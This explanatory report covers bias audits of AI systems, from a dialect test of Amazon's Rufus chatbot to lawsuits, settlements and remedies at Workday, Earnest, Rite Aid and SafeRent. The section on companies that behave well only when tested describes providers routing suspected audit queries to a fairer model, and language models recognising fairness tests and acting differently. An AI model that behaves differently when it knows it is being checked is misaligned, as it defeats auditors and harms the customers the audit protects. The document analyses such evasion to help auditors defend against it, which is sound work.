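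The researchers then made each question less formal in three steps, first putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors such as swapped or missing letters. With 30 questions, six dialects and four levels of formality, they had 720 prompts. They typed these into the app by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history each time.

They scored every answer on two measures. An answer was unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or replied that it lacked the information. It was incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page.

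Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to the Indian and Singaporean English versions. Typing errors made the problem worse, because Rufus interpreted misspelled questions less accurately when they were also in one of these dialects. When both versions contained typing errors, questions in Singaporean English still got significantly more incorrect answers than those in standard American English.

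The researchers also found that Rufus made more errors when a question omitted the verb "to be", as questions in African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question omitted it, Rufus answered incorrectly 69% of the time (25 of 36), because it searched for other products instead of answering. Harvey and colleagues suggest that Amazon could improve the service a great deal by training Rufus on this pattern. The omitted verb can't be the whole explanation, though, since Indian English doesn't usually omit it.

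The percentages might not hold for other products, because these 144 prompts came from only six questions. The audit was also a weak test for Chicano English, since the program left many questions unchanged when converting them to that dialect. Because software wrote the dialect versions, Harvey and colleagues caution that they tested how Rufus responds to certain kinds of text, not how it treats the people who speak those dialects. Speakers of a dialect vary, and many write to a shop differently from how they talk.

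A bad answer about a jacket does little harm, but if the card issuer's chatbot misread "my hours cut, my rent late", it could send a customer to the wrong page when she needed to ask for lower payments. An outsider could test that chatbot the same way if it answers people without an account.

#### Problems with earlier dialect tests

Harvey and colleagues also criticise earlier research, including a well-known 2024 study in *Nature*. In that study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English, and asked them to judge the writers. The models linked the African American English tweets with less prestigious jobs and more crime.

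The pairs came from a dataset in which paid online workers had rewritten real tweets in standard English. The workers were instructed to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, which makes a tweet more formal without changing its dialect. They were also supposed to keep most swear words but often removed them, and in more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. A model might therefore have reacted to rudeness or informality rather than dialect.

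This criticism weakens the earlier result without overturning it. Harvey and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with cleaner pairs, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain. They also object that some of the earlier tests asked a model to choose between life in prison and the death penalty for the writer of a tweet, which reveals little about how a customer-service chatbot treats people who ask it for help. They argue that a test of that treatment has to use questions customers would really ask.

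#### Testing a copy

Because typing 720 questions by hand is slow, Harvey and colleagues also built an imitation of Rufus so they could send 1,620 prompts automatically. They made it by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it gave an unsure answer, and both gave unsure answers more often to prompts in the less common dialects.

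The 90% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because high agreement is easier to reach when most answers are of the same kind. The imitation also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it couldn't show whether answers were correct. An imitation can help find questions worth asking the real system, but a company can fairly reject it as evidence about its own product.

### Companies that behave well only when tested

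From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A company could cheat an audit of its model in a similar way. If a regulator announced an audit, or thousands of requests came from one account, the company could send the suspected test requests to a fairer model or correct the answers before returning them.

A simpler version of this has already happened, according to a Reuters report described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for fraudulent advertisements. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. The library looked clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

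A model may also act differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. In an experiment described earlier, models usually recognised a fairness test when researchers asked them about it afterwards.

#### How few answers need to change

Godinot and colleagues prove that faking a fair result takes very little work. To bring a gap in approval rates down to the level an auditor allows, a company has to change at least

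(real gap − allowed gap) × number of test cases in the smaller group

of its answers. To hide one percentage point in a test of 400 cases, divided evenly between two groups, it needs to change only two.

Suppose a regulator sends the invented card issuer 4,000 letters, 2,000 from each group, and allows group A's approval rate to be up to two percentage points higher than group B's. The hardship model's real gap on these letters is seven points, so the issuer must hide five points to pass. It can do this by changing 100 of group B's refusals to approvals (0.05 × 2,000 = 100) and reporting the model's real decisions on the other 3,900 letters.

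The regulator's simplest defence is to include some cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because ordinary users submitted them earlier. If the issuer changes one of those, the regulator can see the difference. The chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

where *m* is the number of changed answers, *n* the number of test cases, *k* the number of known cases, and *q* the chance that the issuer fails to recognise a known case. With 100 changes among 4,000 answers and 30 known cases that the issuer can't recognise, the regulator has a 53% chance of catching it. With 100 known cases the chance is 92%, but it drops to 72% if the issuer can recognise half of them.

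#### Hiding the test inside a larger one

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which answers the regulator wants. The regulator asks the company to answer a much larger set of cases, then sends an encrypted request for the answers it wants. The company's computers can process this request without revealing the regulator's choices to the company. The company must also commit to all its answers beforehand, so it can't change them during the audit.

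If the regulator in the example asks for answers to 40,000 letters and secretly uses 4,000, the issuer has to change about 1,000 answers for an even chance of passing. To be 95% sure of passing, it must change about 1,450, because the 4,000 could by chance include too few of the false answers. This raises the share of false answers from 2.5% to 3.6%, and the regulator's chance of catching the issuer with 30 known cases from 53% to 67%.

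This defence has two weaknesses when the company uses a language model. The regulator needs real answers to compare with, and customers' decision letters are a poor source because the company has the same cases on file and would recognise them. A language model can also give different answers to the same case, even when the company is honest. If 7% of answers changed on a second reading, an honest company would have an 89% chance of giving a different answer in at least one of 30 known cases. The regulator would therefore have to count the mismatches and compare them with the model's normal variation, or require the company to switch the variation off.

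#### Asking about similar cases

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) offers a defence that doesn't require known answers. The auditor submits one case from each group and receives only the comparison, such as "the model approves the first and refuses the second". This limits how much the auditor learns about the model, which weakens a company's argument that an audit would expose its trade secrets.

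If the company may be lying, the auditor repeats each comparison with many similar cases and accepts the most common result. This works as long as most of the replies are right. The chance of a misleading reply is at most *p* + *r* − *pr*, where *p* is the highest chance that the company falsifies a reply and *r* is the chance that a similar case would get a different result even if the company replied honestly. This upper limit has to stay below one half.

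The number of repetitions an auditor needs rises steeply as the share of falsified replies approaches that limit. Suppose the auditor needs 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence in the result, and similar cases would get different replies 5% of the time if the company falsified none. Ajarra and Basu's formula then requires 43 repetitions of each comparison if the company falsifies 10% of its replies and 1,082 if it falsifies 40%.

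In their experiments, the method worked well with far fewer queries than such worst-case formulas suggest. They tested it on a simple model trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, with an adversary that could falsify a reply up to 40% of the time. The average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the adversary failed to hide the gap in any of five runs. A rival method, which first tries to reconstruct the whole model, had no error when the company was honest, but under attack its error rose to 0.074 and the adversary hid the gap in 20% of runs.

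Ajarra and Basu used small models on standard research datasets, and their assumption about the company is generous. A company that sent every test query to a fairer model would falsify far more than half of the replies that mattered, and repeating the queries would only produce the same false result. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) raises another possibility, that the company works through a dishonest auditor.

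For a public chatbot, the best way to keep the company from recognising a test is probably the old method of using test customers. They use ordinary accounts, spread their questions over several weeks and write like everyone else. If outsiders cannot question a model, the regulator can instead demand records of decisions the company made before it knew anyone would check.

### State Farm and the evidence needed to sue

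A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records through a process that US courts call discovery. But a customer first has to allege enough facts to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible, and she usually knows only what happened to her.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of her claim for storm damage to her roof. She alleged that its fraud-detection software subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny, causing more paperwork and longer delays. She had no access to the software, so her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork.

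The survey couldn't show that an algorithm caused the difference. Only 151 respondents were Black, the answers relied on respondents' memories of their insurance claims, and the groups may have had different kinds of damage. But the plaintiffs didn't need to prove their case at that stage. In September 2023, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed some of the legal claims but let the main one, a disparate-impact claim under housing law, continue. State Farm disputes the allegations, and no court appears to have decided yet whether it discriminated.

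The survey may be the most useful part of the case for a customer who suspects a pattern, because asking other customers about delays and documents requires nothing from the company.

### Whether a supplier can be liable

The most closely watched US case on AI suppliers concerns job applicants rather than customers. Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its software, which many employers use to screen applications, discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its clients make the hiring decisions.

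In January 2024 the court dismissed the first version of the case because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to go ahead. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, she reasoned that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring to another company, and that the other company can be liable as well.

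In her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let most of the case proceed. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out using proxies for disability, such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools look only at qualifications.

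These rulings establish that a supplier can be sued as an agent, but they don't decide whether Workday discriminated. They interpret employment laws that expressly cover agents, so they don't bind a court in a credit case. But Regulation B counts anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions as a creditor, so a supplier whose score in effect decides who gets a loan might face a similar argument. Since July 2026, though, a customer would also have to show under that rule that the discrimination was intentional.

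The case also shows how little discovery can produce. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which Workday asks the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that the discovery data doesn't include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age.

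Those are serious problems for the plaintiffs, if Workday describes the data correctly. Another of its arguments is weaker. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But applicants who were hired had no reason to join the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs would report mostly rejections whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would have to include the hired applicants. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

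## Correcting the model and the decisions already made

An alarm, a complaint or a lawsuit may show that a model is refusing one group too often long before anybody knows why. The company has to repair the model, and it also has to do something for the customers it has already refused. A sensible order of work is:

1. Limit or stop the use. The invented card issuer can suspend the hardship model's refusals and let it keep granting requests.
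2. Preserve the records. Turn off automatic deletion, and save the model version, instructions and cut-off before anyone changes them.
3. Confirm the gap. Look for a broken data feed or wrong group labels, then recalculate from the original decisions.
4. Locate the cause.
5. Choose a repair.
6. Retest the whole process, including staff, on cases that played no part in choosing the repair.
7. Redo past decisions.
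8. Tell customers and the authorities.

Suspending refusals comes before confirming the gap because a false alarm does little harm. If staff spend six minutes on each case the model would refuse, a two-week suspension takes about 300 hours of their time. If the gap is real, letting refusals continue for those two weeks would lead to about 200 extra refusals in group B. Some customers, such as those facing eviction, also can't wait for the later steps and need a person to make a new decision that week.

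To locate the cause, the issuer changes one part of the process at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Possible cause | What to do with the stored cases | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove names, postcodes or another field and rerun the model | The gap shrinks |
| Instructions | Restore an earlier wording and rerun the model | The gap shrinks |
| Cut-off | Move it up and down | The gap changes sharply near the current cut-off |
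| Staff | Compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions | The gap is larger in the final decisions |

### The Earnest Operations settlement

A company may find several causes of bias at once, as Massachusetts alleged at the student lender Earnest Operations. In July 2025 the state announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million and change its lending practices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, lists the allegations and terms. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. It settled without a lawsuit, so no court ruled on the claims.

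Earnest's automated process generally had three stages, which it called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included fixed rules for refusing anyone who missed a threshold. Earnest's models also produced a score used to recommend whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate.

Until June 2023, Earnest had a fixed rule of refusing every non-citizen without a green card. It applied the rule at the first stage, before these applicants had submitted a full application, so nobody considered whether they could repay.

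Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans also used the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid their loans. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

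Staff decisions were also inconsistent. Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could in practice overrule the model on approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and did not routinely record them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

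Refused applicants could not rely on the reasons they received. Earnest's employees chose up to three from a drop-down menu, but some versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the case went to an employee who did not know why the lending model had refused the applicant.

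The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy, but the officer never received one.

Part of the case relied on disparate impact under federal credit law. Regulation B has since stopped recognising disparate impact, but the state also used its own consumer-protection law. In *Disparate Impact Lives*, a law firm's commentary, Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) say that state powers are in many ways stronger than federal ones, and that concern about college default rates had faded as lenders changed their practices. Earnest settled nearly eight years after it dropped the variable, so repairing a model does not end a company's responsibility for earlier decisions.

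#### What Earnest must do

| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Set up a written governance system and an oversight team with a named chair; review data practices every year; let anyone at Earnest report suspected bias without repercussions |
| Policies | Write rules for designing and using models, handling bias concerns and documenting development decisions |
| Models | Test for fair lending every year and after certain events; keep an inventory of algorithms, data, settings, dates of use and test results |
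| Records | Keep each decision for four years; record each application's inputs, the model's prediction and its use, the outcome, the price and any later missed payments |
| Fixed rules | Test every year; record thresholds and dates of use; name a person responsible |
| Staff decisions | Train underwriters; check their decisions every year; control overrides; keep records for four years |
| Refusal notices | Use interpretable models; have a way to check every reason on every notice; give specific and accurate reasons |
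| Bans | Stop using college default rates, school rank and the green-card rule; do not ask applicants for access to social media accounts |
| Reports to the state | Review compliance, correct any failures and report; then report every year for three years and supply data on request |

Earnest must test annually and also define "trigger events" that require another test. The settlement gives five examples: an updated model, a new model, credible employee complaints, changes in regulators' guidance, and changes in industry norms or best practice that affect its models. The list omits customer complaints and a widening gap in outcomes. A company copying it should add both, because a supplier can update a model without telling anyone.

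These controls protect future applicants. The $2.5 million went to the state, which may use it to compensate consumers but doesn't have to. The settlement doesn't require Earnest to reconsider applications it has already refused.

### Remedies at Rite Aid and SafeRent

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The agency also said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*,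 the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier.

The FTC signed a settlement with Rite Aid in December 2023, and a judge approved it two months later. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos connected with the system, and any data or models derived from them. Before using any other system that identifies or analyses customers by their physical traits, it must test the error rate and compare it across groups. With some exceptions for safety, it must also tell customers when it takes potentially harmful action against them because of a match. It must answer complaints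 within 37 days.

The FTC's summary of the terms includes no payment to people whom Rite Aid had misidentified. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, which may be part of the reason. Deleting the data probably also made those people harder to find. A company that may owe customers compensation should identify them before it deletes anything, and raise the problem with the regulator if an order requires deletion.

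SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants for landlords, agreed to pay some of the people affected. Two Black women who used housing vouchers sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. But public agencies pay landlords more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al.* by Cohen Milstein, the women's lawyers. *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, from ABC News, reports that SafeRent argued it did not make the final decisions. The judge still let the housing claims proceed, and SafeRent then settled without admitting wrongdoing.

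SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. The applicants' lawyers received $1.1 million of this, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The remaining $1.175 million also had to cover administration and $10,000 for each of the two women who brought the case.

SafeRent's records showed which applicants it had advised landlords to decline or accept with conditions, but the settlement covered only voucher holders whom landlords had refused because of the score. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) therefore required an administrator to notify everyone in Massachusetts who had received such a recommendation since May 2020. They had 90 days to claim. They had to either prove that they had held a voucher or swear to it and let the administrator check with housing agencies. Black and Hispanic applicants also had to declare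 their race to claim as members of a race-based group. People who qualified under both the income and race claims got one and a half times as much as those who qualified under one. In the agreement's example, with $1 million left and 400 claimants of each kind, the payments would be $1,500 and $1,000 per person.

Everyone with the same status got the same payment, no matter how much the refusal had harmed them. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), people covered by the settlement who did not opt out lost the right to sue SafeRent over the same claims, even if they never applied for money.

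For five years, SafeRent must also leave its score off reports about voucher holders unless the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, has found the score valid for voucher holders.

### Choosing a repair

Removing a variable works well when the variable adds little to the decision. The issuer can remove names because they reveal nothing about need. But other data may carry the same information, which may be why Earnest had to give up school rank as well as college default rates. An old variable can also influence a new model that never receives it. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could learn to use other data to give lower scores to graduates of the colleges that the old variable penalized.

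The quickest way to correct a language model is to change its instructions. This makes most sense when a particular line causes the bias, such as an instruction to prefer "established" customers. Adding a general request to be fair is less reliable, because it has had mixed results in experiments. Either change needs a full paired test.

Retraining takes longer, and the company needs trustworthy examples and access to the model. If the issuer retrained a model on its old hardship decisions, the model would learn to repeat them. Decisions from its expert panel would be better, but the panel would have to make far more of them than it needs for testing.

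Withdrawing the model stops its errors immediately, but staff then have to decide every request themselves and may be biased too. SafeRent's partial withdrawal has a similar weakness, because landlords who no longer get its score for a voucher holder can still get the underlying report and an ordinary credit score from another company, and may judge her just as harshly on those.

The issuer also needs to check how a repair closed the gap. If the new model approved 63% of group A instead of 70%, the two groups' approval rates would be equal, but 980 more people a month would lose their relief and nobody in group B would gain.

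### Separate cut-offs for each group

A company that can't change a model can change how it uses the model's scores. One common method sets a different cut-off for each group to bring their rates closer together. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested this on the 21 combinations of model and dataset that it later monitored. The table shows some of the gaps between the highest and lowest groups, in percentage points. (Logistic regression is a simple scoring formula, while gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees.)

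| Data | Groups | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | Race | Gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Healthcare use | Race | Logistic regression | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Healthcare use | Race | Random forest | 8.9 | 25.3 |
| Consumer loans | Income | Gradient boosting | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Consumer loans | Income | Logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Farm business loans | Type of business | Gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

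The method mostly helped when the gap was large. It narrowed nine of the 14 gaps above 20 points but widened three of the four below five points. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school data, so the evidence on large gaps is weaker than the count suggests.

The five failures among the large gaps seem to have been avoidable. Four disappeared when the study left out groups of fewer than 30 people. The fifth involved a random forest that had nearly memorised its training data, so cut-offs chosen on that data did not suit new people. Choosing the cut-offs on data the model had not seen reduced that gap from 23.5 points to 0.7. The same change fixed the healthcare failure in the table.

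The consumer-loan results show how equalizing predictions across income groups can make things worse. Gradient boosting had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Separate cut-offs made those rates almost equal, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have turned away at least ten times as many people as before. The fairness rule may not have caused all of the increase, because the method also changed how it balanced the two kinds of error.

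The issuer's seven-point gap falls in the range where the study has the least evidence, with three results, all from one healthcare dataset. Two of the three improved.

The law is a stronger reason for the issuer to avoid this repair. If the pass mark is 60 for one race and 57 for another, two customers who score 58 can get different answers because of their race. That is disparate treatment, which federal credit law still forbids. US employment law has expressly banned different cut-offs by race or sex on hiring tests since 1991. The issuer would also have to guess most customers' race, and would apply the wrong cut-off when it guessed wrong.

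### Reopening 38,520 refusals

Suppose the issuer repairs the hardship model after it has run for six months. In that time the issuer has refused 38,520 requests, 25,200 from group A and 13,320 from group B. Group B has had 2,520 more refusals than it would have had at group A's rate, but the issuer can't tell from the files which refusals those are.

Resubmitting the letters with different names would not reliably identify them. In the issuer's paired test, swapping names changed some answers in both directions, so a changed answer might be due to chance. The method would also miss refusals that staff caused.

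The true number of wrongful refusals may also be quite different from 2,520, because legitimate factors may explain part of the gap and the model may have wrongly refused many people in group A too. To estimate it, the issuer can have two experts decide 400 randomly chosen refusals, which takes about 80 hours. If they would have granted 60 of them (15%), the estimate is about 5,800 wrongful refusals, give or take 1,350.

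The table compares the issuer's choices using invented figures, including $300 in fees and interest that a wrongful refusal cost the customer and $4 for six minutes of a reviewer's time. The costs leave out the hardship relief itself.

| Choice | Cost | What a wrongly refused customer gets | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen all 38,520 refusals | About $1.9 million | $300 and lower payments | Anyone whose case the reviewer gets wrong |
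| Pay every refused customer $300 | $11.6 million | $300 | Anyone who still needs lower payments |
| Divide the loss from 2,520 refusals among everyone refused | $756,000 | $20 | Anyone who lost more than $20 |
| Divide the same sum among group B's refused customers | $756,000 | $57, if she is in group B | Wrongly refused customers in group A, and most of those in group B |
| Invite claims, as in the SafeRent case | About $190,000 if 10% claim | $300 and lower payments, if she claims | Wrongly refused customers who do not claim |

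Reopening every refusal is the best choice here. It would take 3,852 hours, or about ten weeks for ten reviewers, which is about 40 minutes of work for each wrongful refusal. It gives customers the relief they asked for without the issuer needing to know anybody's race. A claims process takes much less work, but mainly because most people don't claim. SafeRent needed information that only the applicants had, whereas the issuer already has the letters.

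Reopening cases will achieve little if reviewers miss as many errors as before. They caught only 15% of the errors inserted in the earlier test, and at that rate they would find about 870 of the 5,800 wrongful refusals. Reviewers should read the original letters with the customer's name, the old decision and the model's recommendation hidden, and the issuer should test them again with known errors.

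If the repaired model has passed its tests, the issuer can run it on all the refused letters and immediately grant the requests it recommends granting. Reviewers can then go through the rest, starting with customers who mentioned rent or have since missed payments. They should judge each request on the facts when it was made, so that a customer who has since found work can still get her late fees back. The issuer should also correct its reports to credit bureaus of any missed payments that the relief would have prevented.

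Paying by rule is better when little money is at stake. If the issuer's marketing score cost the average customer a $3 discount, reading each file at $4 would cost more than the discount itself, so the issuer could credit every affected account instead. A rule is also useful when a company has deleted the letters. The company can refund the late fees each customer paid after being refused, so that people who lost more get more back.

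These rules should apply to everyone affected, whatever their group. A company that chose to pay only one race would face much the same legal objection as one that used separate cut-offs for each race. SafeRent's payments were based on race, but they settled discrimination claims that applicants had already brought, and a judge approved them.

### Telling customers and the authorities

When the issuer reverses a refusal, it should write to tell the customer that the first decision was wrong, what relief starts now, how much money she will get back and whom to call if the amount is too low. If the refusal stands, the issuer should still tell her that someone reopened her case, why the answer is the same and how to appeal. It shouldn't make her give up legal claims to receive relief she should already have had.

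Whether a company must report the problem to a regulator depends on where it operates and which law it may have broken, so its lawyers need to check as soon as it confirms the gap. Reporting voluntarily carries some risk, but cooperation can help. Massachusetts cited Earnest's cooperation as one reason for settling. Earnest then had up to 180 days to review its compliance, 90 to correct failures and 60 to report, a total of eleven months. That is too slow for customers who can't pay their rent, so the issuer could send a first report within weeks, giving the number of refusals, the dates, the steps it has taken and a deadline for reopening the cases.

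Other companies may need to know too. Rite Aid had to contact every outside company that had received its images or data derived from them. The issuer should tell any debt collectors pursuing customers it wrongly refused. It should also tell the model's supplier, whose other clients may have the same problem.

Customers with open accounts can get their money as an automatic credit. Those who have closed their accounts or moved are harder to reach, and some may have moved because they lost their homes after the refusal. SafeRent's administrator had to search for new addresses when letters came back, and the issuer should do the same.
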